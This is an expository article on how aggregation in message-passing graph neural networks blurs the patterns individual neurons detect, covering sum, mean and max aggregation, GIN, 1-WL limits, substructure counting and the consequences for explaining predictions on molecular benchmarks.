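# How Message-Passing Aggregation Blurs the Patterns That Graph Neural Networks Detect, and What This Means for Explaining Their Decisions

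## What a message-passing network computes and what an explanation of it should show

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input. The graph consists of nodes, edges joining pairs of nodes, and usually a list of numbers, called features, for each node. GNNs are commonly used in drug discovery and fraud detection. Most work by message passing, a repeated step in which each node updates its vector using its neighbours' vectors. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue, as others have, that this step pools the neighbours too indiscriminately. On this view, units inside the network respond to many loosely related neighbourhoods instead of one specific subgraph, and explanations of the network's decisions miss the structure that mattered.

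A trained network receives a molecule made of a benzene ring with a nitro group attached (a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens) and predicts that the compound is mutagenic, meaning that it causes genetic mutations. A chemist would first want to know which atoms the prediction depended on. But highlighting those atoms doesn't show whether the network responds to nitro groups specifically or to any nitrogen with oxygen nearby, or whether the nitro group would still affect the prediction without the ring. Chemists can describe such patterns exactly in SMARTS, a notation that specifies atom types and the bonds between them. Geng and colleagues point out that current explanations of GNNs rarely reach that precision.

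### The layer equation

In a molecular graph the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. An atom's features are typically a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position for its element and 0 everywhere else. Write $h_v^{(0)}$ for the features of node $v$ and $N(v)$ for its neighbours. Each layer then computes, for every node,

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{UPD}\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\,\{\!\{\,\mathrm{MSG}(h_v^{(l)}, h_u^{(l)}) : u \in N(v)\,\}\!\}\Big)$$

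MSG turns each neighbour's vector into a message, which in some networks also depends on the type of bond. AGG, the aggregation, combines the messages into a single vector. The double braces mark a multiset, an unordered collection that can contain repeated items. A node's neighbours have no particular order, so the aggregation must give the same result for every order. UPD then combines the aggregated vector with the node's own vector and applies learned weights and a non-linear function.

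The usual aggregations are the sum, the mean and the maximum, each taken coordinate by coordinate. The nitrogen in a nitro group has one carbon and two oxygens as neighbours. If the first coordinate stands for carbon and the second for oxygen, the messages are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). Their sum is (1, 2), their mean is (1/3, 2/3) and their maximum is (1, 1). So the sum keeps the counts, the mean keeps only the proportions, and the maximum keeps only which elements are present. Each aggregation can give the same result for different neighbourhoods.

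Three architectures recur in the literature. The graph convolutional network (GCN) sums the vectors of a node and its neighbours, each weighted by $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ is a node's number of neighbours plus one. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) takes a plain sum and passes it through a small multi-layer network. The graph attention network (GAT) takes a weighted average and learns to compute the weights from the vectors.

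To classify a whole molecule, the network then combines all the node vectors into one vector for the graph, again by sum, mean or maximum. This step is called readout or pooling. A final classifier turns the graph vector into class scores.

### Neurons and what reaches them

A neuron in a message-passing network is one coordinate of the hidden vector in a given layer. Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, define it as one row of the layer's activation matrix, whose columns are the nodes. The network applies the same weights at every node, as He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) explain in *MINAR*, so a neuron has one activation per atom, or thirty on a molecule of thirty atoms. Determining what a neuron detects therefore means finding which atoms, in which surroundings, receive a high value.

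One layer brings in a node's direct neighbours, two layers bring in their neighbours as well, and after $L$ layers the node's activation can depend only on nodes at most $L$ steps away. This region is the node's receptive field. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) bases its explanation method on the fact that a node's computation graph, the part of the input that feeds into its vector, contains everything the network uses for its prediction at that node.

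The order in which information arrives also matters, and the computation tree records it. If the root is one oxygen of the nitro group, its only neighbour is the nitrogen, so the tree has one branch, leading to N. The nitrogen's neighbours are a ring carbon and two oxygens, so three branches leave N, one to C and two to O. One of those two oxygens is the root itself, but the tree does not mark it as the root. With plain one-hot features, the root's vector after two layers would be the same if both oxygens were atoms other than the root.

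The receptive field can also include bonds at its boundary that the tree leaves out. When a single-layer network processes a triangle of atoms, the bond between the root's two neighbours lies inside the receptive field, but the tree stops before reaching it. Such trees, rather than the subgraph itself, determine what a standard message-passing network can tell apart, and the Weisfeiler-Leman colour-refinement procedure (the 1-WL test) characterises this limit exactly.

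### Sharp and fuzzy patterns

Choose a threshold $\tau_k$ for neuron $k$. The neuron's pattern is then the set of all neighbourhoods whose central node gets an activation above it:

$$P_k = \{(G, v) : h_v^{(l)}[k] > \tau_k\}$$

A neuron's pattern is sharp if there is a small graph, with atom and bond labels and one marked position, such that the neuron is active on a node exactly when that node occupies the marked position in a copy of the graph. For example, a neuron that is active on the nitrogen of every nitro group and on no other atom has a sharp pattern, however much the rest of the molecule varies. The pattern is fuzzy if the neighbourhoods that activate the neuron are too varied for a single subgraph to describe. In practice, sharpness is a matter of degree and depends on the activation threshold and the data. A neuron may look sharp on a set of molecules that happens to contain no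 near misses.

A fuzzy concept can still be intelligible. Xuanyuan and colleagues use a different standard, calling a concept interpretable if a person who knows its description in words can accurately predict which nodes belong to it. In a network trained to sort graphs of film actors by genre, they found a neuron that activates for nodes with at most seven neighbours. Anyone can apply that description, but no single subgraph with a fixed set of neighbours captures it, because a node with two neighbours and a node with seven both qualify. A good score on their measure is therefore not evidence of a sharp pattern.

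### Kinds of explanation

The chemist's questions need different kinds of explanation. An instance-level, or local, explanation concerns one prediction. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, represent it as a subgraph of the input containing the parts most relevant to the output. GNNExplainer, by Ying and colleagues, searches for a small subgraph that leaves as little uncertainty as possible about the prediction when the network runs on that subgraph alone. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, kept this aim but trained a second network, PGExplainer, to assign importance to edges across many graphs at once.

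Both are post-hoc explainers, which are applied to a network after it has been trained. A self-explainable GNN instead produces its explanation while computing the prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides such designs for graphs into those that extract a subgraph from each input and those that learn patterns shared by many inputs.

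A model-level, or global, explanation describes what the network has learned over a whole dataset, often as an example graph for each class. XGNN, an early method of this type, generates a graph that maximises the score of a chosen class. Xuanyuan and colleagues criticise it because the user still has to work out what matters in the generated graph.

Logical rules also state how the parts combine. Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet (2025), in *On Logic-based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, object that highlighting nodes and subgraphs often leaves it unclear how they contribute to the prediction. For example, in a dataset that Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022) built for *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, a graph belongs to class 1 when it contains exactly two of three shapes (a house, a grid and a wheel). A graph with all three belongs to class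 0, and highlighting them correctly identifies the relevant shapes but doesn't show why the graph is in that class.

To recover such rules, Azzolin and colleagues cluster the subgraphs that a local explainer returns, treat each cluster as a concept, and fit a Boolean formula over the concepts to the network's predictions. On this dataset, the formulas gave the correct label for 98% of test graphs. However, the method misses whatever the local explainer missed. *LogicXGNN* (2025) describes a method that starts from predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions on a node and its neighbourhood. The method records which predicates hold for each correctly classified training graph, and a decision tree turns the resulting table of zeros and ones into rules.

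None of these forms has to describe individual neurons. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) observe in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* that most work on interpreting GNNs identifies which nodes or edges mattered, not what features the network formed internally.

### The recurring datasets

Five datasets come up again and again. The sizes below are those that Geng and colleagues list.

| Dataset | Graphs | What the label depends on | Structure usually taken as the reason |
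|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 1,000 | A house or a five-node cycle attached to a random graph | The attached motif |
| BAMultiShapes | 1,000 | Exactly two of house, grid and wheel, or else none, one or all three | The combination of motifs |
| MUTAG | 188 | Whether a compound is mutagenic | Nitro groups and carbon rings |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | Whether a compound is mutagenic | NO₂ and NH₂ groups |
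| BBBP | 2,050 | Whether a compound crosses the blood–brain barrier | No planted motif |

The first two datasets are synthetic, with base graphs from the Barabási–Albert model, which grows a random graph by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones. A motif is a small subgraph that recurs across graphs. The house motif is a square with a triangular roof, or equivalently a five-node cycle with one extra edge, so the two classes of BA-2Motifs differ very little.

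*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version in which every node starts with the value 1, so only structure can separate the classes. A three-layer GIN classifies all the test graphs correctly. Geng and colleagues also obtained 100% accuracy with GIN, but 58.3% with GCN and 48.2% with GAT, which is no better than guessing. GAT likely fails because it averages node values, and the average of identical values is the same whatever the graph looks like.

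The molecular sets have no planted rule, and papers use their names inconsistently. Luo and colleagues call the 4,337-molecule set "MUTAG", and so does *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024), which identifies the test organism as the bacterium *S. typhimurium*. Here, "MUTAG" refers only to the set of 188 molecules.

The supposedly correct explanations for these datasets are also less certain than those for the synthetic ones. Luo and colleagues treat NO₂ and NH₂ groups as the true explanation for mutagenic molecules and leave out carbon rings because rings occur in both classes. In one of their examples, they count it as an error that GNNExplainer returned the carbon rings with part of a nitro group. But Azzolin and colleagues note that rings can matter too, since molecules with at least three fused rings are more often mutagenic than molecules with fewer. In the network that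 Xuanyuan and colleagues trained on MUTAG, neurons for carbon rings typically had much larger weights in the final output than neurons for nitro groups.

That was a different network on a smaller dataset, so it does not show that GNNExplainer's answer was correct. It does show that "critical structure" can mean either the subgraph that determines the correct label or the subgraph that determines the model's decision. A network can reach the correct label using the wrong subgraph, and a faithful explanation would then identify that subgraph instead of the chemically relevant one.

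### Three claims to keep apart

The argument that aggregation blurs what a GNN detects contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

Aggregation loses information if it maps different neighbourhoods to the same vector, because nothing computed from that vector can then tell them apart. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) claim that this happens in *Disentangled Graph Representation Based on Substructure-Aware Graph Optimal Matching Kernel Convolutional Networks*. They describe neighbour aggregation as a procedure that becomes differentiable, and hence trainable, by giving up injectivity, the property that different inputs always give different outputs. For a given aggregation, the claim can be proved by finding two different neighbourhoods that map to the same vector, or disproved by showing that none exist.

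The claim that neurons are unselective, meaning that each one detects a fuzzy pattern, can be true even when no information is lost. For example, a layer of twenty neurons may give every neighbourhood its own vector while each neuron responds to a broad mixture of neighbourhoods, much as a telephone number identifies one subscriber although many numbers share each digit. Only measurements on trained networks can show how often this happens.

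The claim that explainers fail means that they do not recover what the network encodes. An explainer could mark the wrong atoms even if the network had a neuron that responded only to nitro groups. Proszewska and Siddharth discuss one possible cause that is unrelated to aggregation. Cutting a graph down to test an explanation can produce subgraphs unlike any in the training data, and the network's output on those is a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

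Lost information forces some blurring of neurons, because every neuron computed from a vector shared by two neighbourhoods has the same activation for both. Neurons can also be blurred when no information has been lost. Even when information has been lost, the explainer is not necessarily wrong. If the network maps two molecules to the same vector, an explanation that gives the same reason for both decisions may be exactly right about the network, even if a chemist finds it unsatisfying.

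## How summing and averaging make one neuron respond to many neighbourhoods

Tzeng and Wu (2019), in *Distributed, Egocentric Representations of Graphs for Detecting Critical Structures*, wrote that the neurons in most graph networks of the time "detect only fuzzy patterns". They wanted a network that would identify the critical structures in a graph, meaning the parts that dominate a prediction. To tell an alcohol from an alkane, for example, a network has to find the exact OH group.

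They based the charge on the layer equation. In simplified form, neuron $k$ in a message-passing layer computes

$$h_v[k] = \sigma\Big(w_k \cdot \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u + b_k\Big)$$

where $w_k$ holds the neuron's weights, $b_k$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. The weights multiply the sum, so no weight belongs to any particular neighbour. Tzeng and Wu concluded that it is "hard (if not impossible)" to work back from the weights to the nodes that mattered. They did not inspect the neurons of a trained message-passing network to see how fuzzy the patterns were in practice.

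### A neuron that counts neighbours

Suppose a neuron is meant to recognise the carbon of a carbamate group, which is bonded to one nitrogen and two oxygens. The neuron receives the sum of its neighbours' one-hot vectors, so its input consists of $n$, the number of nitrogen neighbours, and $m$, the number of oxygen neighbours. Suppose it computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2n + m - 3)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For the carbamate carbon the result is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. But an atom with two nitrogen neighbours and no oxygens, such as the central carbon of an amidine, also gives 1. So does an atom with four oxygens and no nitrogens, such as the phosphorus of a phosphate.

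The three sums are (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 4), so the neighbourhoods are still distinguishable after aggregation. The neuron then takes the dot product of each sum with its weights, which gives $2n + m = 4$ for all three, so its output is the same for each. If an atom can have at most four nitrogen and oxygen neighbours in total, there are fifteen possible pairs of counts, and the neuron is active on nine of them. Carbon neighbours have no effect because their weight is zero.

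Whatever its weights, any neuron of this kind that is active on carbamates is also active on carbonates, ureas or both. The quantity inside the ReLU is linear in the counts, so its value for the carbon of a carbamate, (1, 2), is the average of its values for the carbon of a carbonate, (0, 3), and the carbon of a urea, (2, 1). At least one of those two values must therefore be as high as the value for the carbamate.

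Tzeng and Wu made an exception for GAT with a single set of attention weights, because those weights show how much each neighbour counted. This does not make a neuron selective, however. In the slides for their conference talk, Tzeng and Wu point out that this network still applies its filter to one neighbour at a time, so it does not capture interactions between neighbours.

### What the mean and the maximum discard

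The other common aggregations lose information before the neuron applies its weights. The table compares five neighbourhoods, with nitrogen as the first coordinate and oxygen as the second.

| Neighbours | Sum | Mean | Maximum | ReLU(2n + m − 3), from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 N, 2 O | (1, 2) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 N | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 4 O | (0, 4) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
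| 2 N, 4 O | (2, 4) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1, 1) | 5 |
| 1 N, 1 O | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) | 0 |

Averaging gives the same result for one nitrogen and two oxygens as for two nitrogens and four oxygens. Taking the maximum also fails to distinguish either of these from one nitrogen and one oxygen. *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu et al., 2018) proves that, in general, with a suitable encoding of the neighbours, the mean separates two multisets of neighbours exactly when their proportions differ, and the maximum separates them exactly when one contains a kind of neighbour that the other lacks.

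How much this matters depends on how often features repeat. Xu and colleagues tested the aggregations on Reddit discussion threads in which every node had the same feature. Networks with mean aggregation scored 50.0% on the two-class version and 20.0% on the five-class version, no better than guessing, while GIN, which sums, scored 92.4% and 57.5%. Giving each node its number of neighbours as a feature raised the mean-based network to 71.2% and 41.3%. In principle, the network can then recover the sum by multiplying the mean by the number of neighbours.

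The gap was much smaller on molecules. Mean aggregation reached 83.5% accuracy on MUTAG, against 89.4% for the sum, and scored slightly higher than the sum on PTC, another small set of compounds. Xu and colleagues also note that the mean is as powerful as the sum when features are diverse and rarely repeat.

Averaging also lets an extra neighbour switch a neuron off. A neuron that fires only when at least half the neighbours are oxygen stops firing once enough carbons are added. This restricts the rules that can describe such a network. A rule is monotonic if its conclusion survives when more facts are added, and sound if the network never violates it. In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) proved exactly which monotonic rules can be sound for networks with mean aggregation and non-negative weights. They also gave a restricted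 fragment of first-order logic that can explain any prediction of such a network, so exact explanations are possible even when the aggregation loses counts.

The choice of aggregation also affects methods that explain a prediction by passing credit backwards through the network. According to *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), sums and means pass credit to all their inputs, while a maximum passes it to only one. If several sick neighbours could each account for an infection, an explanation that passes through a maximum includes only one of them.

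### The reply from GIN

Xu and colleagues also supplied the main reply to the charge that aggregation must destroy information. Their central lemma concerns multisets of bounded size whose elements come from a countable set. It states that there is a function $f$ for which the sum

$$\sum_{x \in X} f(x)$$

is different for every multiset $X$. Moreover, any function of the multiset can be computed from that sum.

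Decimal notation shows how a single sum can record all of an atom's neighbours. If no atom has more than nine neighbours, we can encode nitrogen as 0.1, oxygen as 0.01 and carbon as 0.001. One nitrogen and two oxygens then add up to 0.12, two nitrogens to 0.2 and four oxygens to 0.04. Each digit counts the neighbours of one element, so the sum identifies the whole multiset.

GIN puts the idea into practice with the update

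$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v^{(l)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(l)}\Big)$$

where MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, a small network with at least one hidden layer. The factor $1+\epsilon$ keeps the central node distinguishable from its neighbours. The perceptron can approximate both the decoding of one sum and the encoding needed for the next. If the readout is injective too, a network with enough layers separates every pair of graphs that the 1-WL test separates.

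Xu and colleagues showed that if a network has no hidden layer and applies only a linear map and a ReLU to each neighbour before summing, with no added constant, some different multisets give equal sums whatever the weights. For example, five neighbours with the value 1 give the same sum as two neighbours with the values 2 and 3, which is $5w$ for a positive weight $w$ and zero for a negative one. Adding a constant and more units may separate such multisets, but a single layer of this kind still cannot approximate every function of a multiset.

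The result also depends on how the network represents its inputs. Summing one-hot vectors loses no information, and *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs* (Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz, 2026) extends this to any features that are orthogonal to one another. But atom features often combine several properties, which makes them non-orthogonal. With the coordinates (nitrogen, oxygen, charged), a charged nitrogen and a neutral oxygen sum to (1, 1, 1), and so do a neutral nitrogen and a charged oxygen. To distinguish these pairs, the network needs a non-linear encoding before the first sum. Features that take arbitrary real values are harder to handle, because no single continuous aggregation can preserve every multiset of them.

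### Exact detectors and shared codes

A perceptron placed after the sum can also repair the carbamate neuron. The expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(n-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-n) - \mathrm{ReLU}(m-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2-m)\big)$$

equals 1 when $n = 1$ and $m = 2$, and 0 for every other pair of whole numbers. The four inner units measure how far the counts are from the intended ones, and the outer unit is active only when that distance is zero. Five units in two layers are therefore enough to detect an exact combination of counts from a plain sum.

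Four of these five units are still unselective. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(n-1)$ is active on every atom with two or more nitrogen neighbours. Someone who inspected the units one by one would find four broad patterns and one exact one, even though the circuit as a whole is exact.

A layer can also preserve all the information without containing any exact detector. For example, one neuron could compute $2n + m$ and another $n + 2m$. Their values would be 4 and 5 for the carbamate carbon, 4 and 2 for the amidine carbon, and 4 and 8 for the phosphate. Together the two values determine $n$ and $m$ for any neighbourhood, although each neuron alone is active on every atom with a nitrogen or oxygen neighbour. A later layer can test for the pair (4, 5) if the task requires it. As Pertl and colleagues note, a concept need not correspond to a single neuron, and may instead correspond to another direction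 in the hidden space or to a non-linear test. Training rewards correct predictions, which a layer can support with or without exact detectors.

Xu and colleagues' theorem thus refutes the general claim that summing must lose information about the neighbours, but it does not show how selective the neurons of a trained GIN are. Tzeng and Wu did not compare their network with GIN, but the two papers share eight graph-classification benchmarks. GIN has the higher reported accuracy on seven of them, including 92.4% against 87.8% on the two-class Reddit set. Tzeng and Wu's network has the higher accuracy on the eighth, MUTAG, with 93.1% against 89.4%. The two papers used different methods to choose settings, so small gaps mean little. But if GIN's neurons are fuzzy, this has not visibly hurt its accuracy.

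### What further layers mix together

If a network simply adds up neighbours' vectors twice, a carbon atom with two carbon neighbours can receive the same total in two different molecules. In one, the first neighbour is bonded to both a nitrogen and an oxygen, as in an amide. In the other, the first neighbour is bonded to the nitrogen and the second to the oxygen. Both totals contain one nitrogen, one oxygen and two copies of the original carbon. That carbon's vector therefore no longer shows whether the nitrogen and the oxygen were attached to the same atom, although the first neighbour's vector still does.

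Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz give a similar example, in which five outer nodes can be attached to either of two neighbours without changing the second-hop sum. One-hot inputs are orthogonal, but their sums generally are not, so the guarantee for plain sums holds only for the first hop. GIN can avoid this loss by giving each neighbour's surroundings a distinct code before adding again. Giving every possible neighbourhood its own coordinate would work, but the number of coordinates would grow exponentially. The codes in a fixed-width layer therefore have to overlap, which is one source of the sharing of directions known as superposition.

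The general pattern is easier to see without the non-linear functions. Pertl and colleagues write the node vectors after $L$ layers approximately as

$$H^{(L)} \approx \sum_{k=0}^{L} \tilde{A}^k X\, \Theta_k$$

Here $X$ contains the input features, $\tilde{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, which holds a weight for each edge, and $\Theta_k$ contains learned coefficients. Each entry of $\tilde{A}^k$ sums the weights of the $k$-step walks between two nodes, including walks that turn back on themselves. In this approximation, each neuron is a weighted sum over walks, and very different subgraphs can produce similar sums.

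When every edge has weight 1, a corner of an isolated square has eight four-step walks that start and end there, two of which go around the square. The centre of a three-armed star has nine, although the star contains no cycle. A neuron that relied on a high number of such walks to detect squares would respond more strongly to the star.

Mixing also makes it harder to say how much each neighbour contributed. Xiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Interpretable Tumor Microenvironment Representations by Fitting Pan-Cancer Cell State–Niche Correlation*, analyse this in a model of how cells in a tumour influence one another. If a network adds two messages and then squares the result, it computes

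$$(m_1 + m_2)^2 = m_1^2 + m_2^2 + 2m_1m_2$$

and the last term belongs to neither sender alone. The original carbamate neuron has the same difficulty. Removing the nitrogen or either oxygen reduces its activation from 1 to 0, so each of the three neighbours appears responsible for all of it. Added together, their contributions come to 3, for an activation of 1.

A second layer makes the problem worse, because a neighbour's message already contains information from that neighbour's own neighbours. In a ring of four atoms, each atom receives information from the opposite atom through both of its neighbours at once. Xiao and colleagues therefore built one part of their model to compute a separate contribution for each neighbouring cell and add these up, with no non-linear step afterwards. The prediction then splits exactly into one term per neighbour.

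Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a sum of separate influences, though clear, cannot express an effect that requires a combination of neighbours, such as one nitrogen together with two oxygens. They therefore added a second part that can. They also accept that multi-layer networks can learn meaningful interaction patterns. Their objection concerns explanation rather than lost information, because nobody can read each sender's share directly from the computation.

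Repeated averaging causes another kind of blurring. Suppose three atoms in a chain have the values 1, 0 and 0, and each atom repeatedly takes the average of itself and its neighbours. After one step the values are 1/2, 1/3 and 0, and after two steps they are 5/12, 5/18 and 1/6. The gap between the two ends has shrunk from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4, and the far atom now carries part of the first atom's signal. GCN smooths in roughly this way, and Pertl and colleagues argue that this pushes different motifs onto the same few directions. Learned weights can counteract the smoothing, as can residual connections, which carry a node's earlier vector past the aggregation step.

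### Cancellation in the readout

The readout can lose more information. Geng and colleagues describe the pooled graph as a "Bag-of-Vectors", in which a negative value can cancel a positive one. For example, a neuron might have the value +1 on the nitrogen of a nitro group, −1 on the nitrogen of an amine and 0 on all other atoms. Its total is then zero both for a molecule with one group of each kind and for a molecule with neither. The classifier must give these two molecules the same output unless another neuron distinguishes them.

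Activations can cancel within a coordinate only if some of them are negative. A ReLU as the last step before pooling prevents this, because it makes every activation zero or more. The classifier may still give a nitro neuron a positive weight and an amine neuron an equal negative one, so that their effects on the class score offset each other. The graph vector then still records both groups, as evidence for and against the class. If an explainer deleted both groups together, the score would not change, but deleting either one alone would change it.

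A mean readout also dilutes local signals. One nitro nitrogen with an activation of 1 contributes 0.1 to the average in a molecule of ten atoms, but only about 0.03 in a molecule of thirty. A classifier with a fixed threshold could detect the nitro group in the small molecule and miss it in the large one.

Summing over the nodes does not by itself cause cancellation. Geng and colleagues' model, SYMGRAPH, replaces message passing with explicit subgraph descriptions. It counts how many nodes satisfy each predicate, and each count is a sum of zeros and ones. These sums avoid cancellation because each predicate has its own coordinate and no entry is negative. Geng and colleagues' proposition that these counts are more expressive than standard readouts covers the minimum, the maximum and the mean, but not the sum.

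### Aggregation without training

Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz asked whether networks need to learn their aggregation at all. Their fixed aggregation features start from a node's own features and repeatedly apply an untrained operation $r$, such as the mean or the maximum, to the neighbours:

$$z_v^{(k)} = r\,\{\!\{\, z_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v) \,\}\!\}$$

where $z_v^{(k)}$ is the result for node $v$ after $k$ hops and $z_v^{(0)}$ contains the node's own features.

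A table with one row per node holds the results for every hop and every operation in adjacent columns. An ordinary perceptron, the only part with trained weights, then learns to classify the rows.

They compared the method with GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE, another standard message-passing network, on 14 node-classification benchmarks. It did better on five, came within the margin of error or one percentage point on another five, and did worse on four. Mean aggregation alone was often among the best choices, and many datasets needed only two hops.

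The large gaps were on Minesweeper, where the task is to find the bombs on a game grid, and Roman-Empire, where GCN scored 91.1% on the validation data and a combination of four fixed operations scored 78.7%. The best trained networks on these datasets used around ten to fifteen layers and relied on residual connections.

Lost information seems to explain part of the Roman-Empire gap. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz tried a fixed aggregation that is lossless in theory, and its test result there, 80.3%, was the best of all their fixed versions but still well below GCN's. On some other datasets, the classifier struggled even to fit the training data because the lossless encoding places similar neighbourhoods far apart.

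Every column in the table has a known meaning, which helps interpretability. On Minesweeper, the most important column according to SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, was the share of neighbouring cells marked as having no bombs nearby. If that share is above zero, the cell cannot contain a bomb. If it is zero, the cell may contain one, but the neighbours' counts may instead come from bombs further away. This ambiguity probably accounts for many of the remaining errors.

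That column is a fuzzy pattern, since many different neighbourhoods have the same share, but it is easy to see what it measures and where it fails. A trained network mixes its coordinates again before each aggregation, and after two layers a coordinate usually has no such simple description. Some of the opacity therefore comes from this learned mixing. The classifier on top of the fixed features also mixes columns, so SHAP shows which columns mattered but not how the classifier combined them.

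The accuracy results also weaken the common inference that a network with a high benchmark score has detected a precise subgraph. A high score is no evidence of this if a simple average over the nearest neighbours is enough for the benchmark. But Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz did not examine whether trained networks compute such averages. All 14 benchmarks involve classifying nodes, mostly with rich features, in citation, shopping and similar networks, and none involves labelling a whole molecule.

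## Which structures message passing cannot single out

A sum like GIN's can preserve everything in the neighbours' vectors, but some graphs differ in ways that no node's neighbours reveal. For example, six identical nodes can form two separate triangles or a single ring. In both graphs, every node has two identical neighbours, so message passing cannot tell the graphs apart.

The 1-WL test, which goes back to a procedure that Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman published in 1968, shows what follows from this. It checks whether two graphs could be isomorphic, meaning identical except for the order in which someone listed the nodes. Each node starts with a colour that stands for its features. In every round, the node's new colour depends on its own colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours:

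$$c^{(t+1)}(v) = \mathrm{HASH}\Big(c^{(t)}(v),\ \{\!\{\, c^{(t)}(u) : u \in N(v) \,\}\!\}\Big)$$

HASH assigns a different colour to each distinct input. The procedure stops when a round no longer splits any group of same-coloured nodes. If some colour then appears more often in one graph than in the other, the graphs are not isomorphic; otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

On a chain of six identical nodes, the first round separates the two ends, which have one neighbour each, from the four inner nodes, which have two. The second round separates the inner nodes next to an end from the two in the middle. On the ring, every node starts white with two white neighbours, so every node turns the same shade of grey. Every node then has two grey neighbours, so the nodes still share one colour after every later round. The two triangles go through the same steps, so the test never distinguishes them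 from the ring.

A message-passing network has the same difficulty. All twelve nodes start with the same vector $h$, aggregate the same multiset $\{\!\{h, h\}\!\}$, and apply the same update. Every neuron therefore has the same activation on all twelve nodes, regardless of the weights or the number of layers. The readout pools six copies of the same vector for each graph, so the class scores are also equal.

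### The theorem behind the example

Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, proved that this happens whenever 1-WL fails to separate two nodes. For every number of rounds $t$ and every choice of weights,

$$c^{(t)}(v) = c^{(t)}(w) \ \Rightarrow\ h_v^{(t)} = h_w^{(t)}$$

The proof is by induction on the layers. Nodes with the same starting colour have the same features. If two nodes share a colour after the next round, they also shared one before it, and their neighbours' colours matched. By the previous step of the proof, the two nodes then had equal vectors, and their neighbours' vectors matched too. The layer therefore has the same input at both nodes and gives the same output.

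Xu and colleagues proved the corresponding result for whole graphs: if a message-passing network gives two graphs different vectors, 1-WL separates them as well. Morris and colleagues showed that, for any labelled graph, suitable weights make a network's vectors match the 1-WL colours exactly. A network must therefore give the same vector to nodes or graphs that 1-WL cannot separate, but after training it may also give the same vector to many that 1-WL can.

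Regular graphs, in which all nodes have the same number of neighbours, are the standard problem case. According to *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021), 1-WL cannot separate any two regular graphs that have the same number of nodes and the same number of neighbours per node. But when $n$ is large, 1-WL can almost certainly identify a graph chosen at random from all graphs with $n$ nodes, and very symmetrical graphs are rare among these.

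### Which patterns a network can count

Explaining a decision means pointing to a pattern inside a graph, which usually requires more than telling two graphs apart. In *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) asked which patterns message passing can count. By their definition, it can count a pattern if, for any two graphs with different counts of that pattern, at least one message-passing network gives different outputs.

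The answer depends on what counts as a copy. A subgraph count includes every place where the pattern's nodes and edges occur, while an induced count excludes places where the graph has additional edges among those nodes. The ring contains six three-node paths by either count. The two triangles also contain six as subgraphs, but none as induced subgraphs, because a third edge always joins the path's endpoints.

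Chen and colleagues proved that message passing cannot count induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. For every such pattern, they constructed two graphs that have different counts but that no message-passing network can distinguish. Message passing can, however, count the subgraph copies of any star, a central node with arms, even when the nodes and edges have labels. For unlabelled stars, a node with $d$ neighbours is the centre of $\binom{d}{k}$ stars with $k$ arms, so adding that number over all nodes gives the total.

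The nitro group, the best-known critical structure in the mutagenicity datasets, is a star centred on its nitrogen, so message passing can count it exactly.

*On the Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Test for Graph Motif Parameters* (2023) settles which other patterns have this property, again including labelled ones. Under its criterion, called hereditary treewidth, 1-WL determines a pattern's subgraph count in every graph exactly when no way of merging non-adjacent nodes with the same label creates a cycle. A chain of four carbons fails because merging its ends produces a triangle, and the six-node ring contains six such chains while the two triangles contain none. The chain N–C–C–O passes because its only two nodes with the same label are adjacent and cannot merge. Labels can therefore make a pattern countable when it would not be without them.

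### A logic that matches message passing

Counting concerns whole graphs. For single nodes, Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, described what message passing can recognise by means of graded modal logic. A formula in this logic is a yes-or-no condition on a node $x$. The simplest formulas name the node's label, such as O$(x)$ for oxygen. Others combine formulas with "not" and "and", or use the quantifier "at least $N$ neighbours satisfy $\varphi$":

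$$\exists^{\geq N} y\,\big(E(x,y) \wedge \varphi(y)\big)$$

where $E(x,y)$ means that an edge joins $x$ and $y$. The centre of a nitro group satisfies

$$\mathrm{N}(x) \ \wedge\ \exists^{\geq 1} y\,\big(E(x,y) \wedge \mathrm{C}(y)\big) \ \wedge\ \exists^{\geq 2} y\,\big(E(x,y) \wedge \mathrm{O}(y)\big)$$

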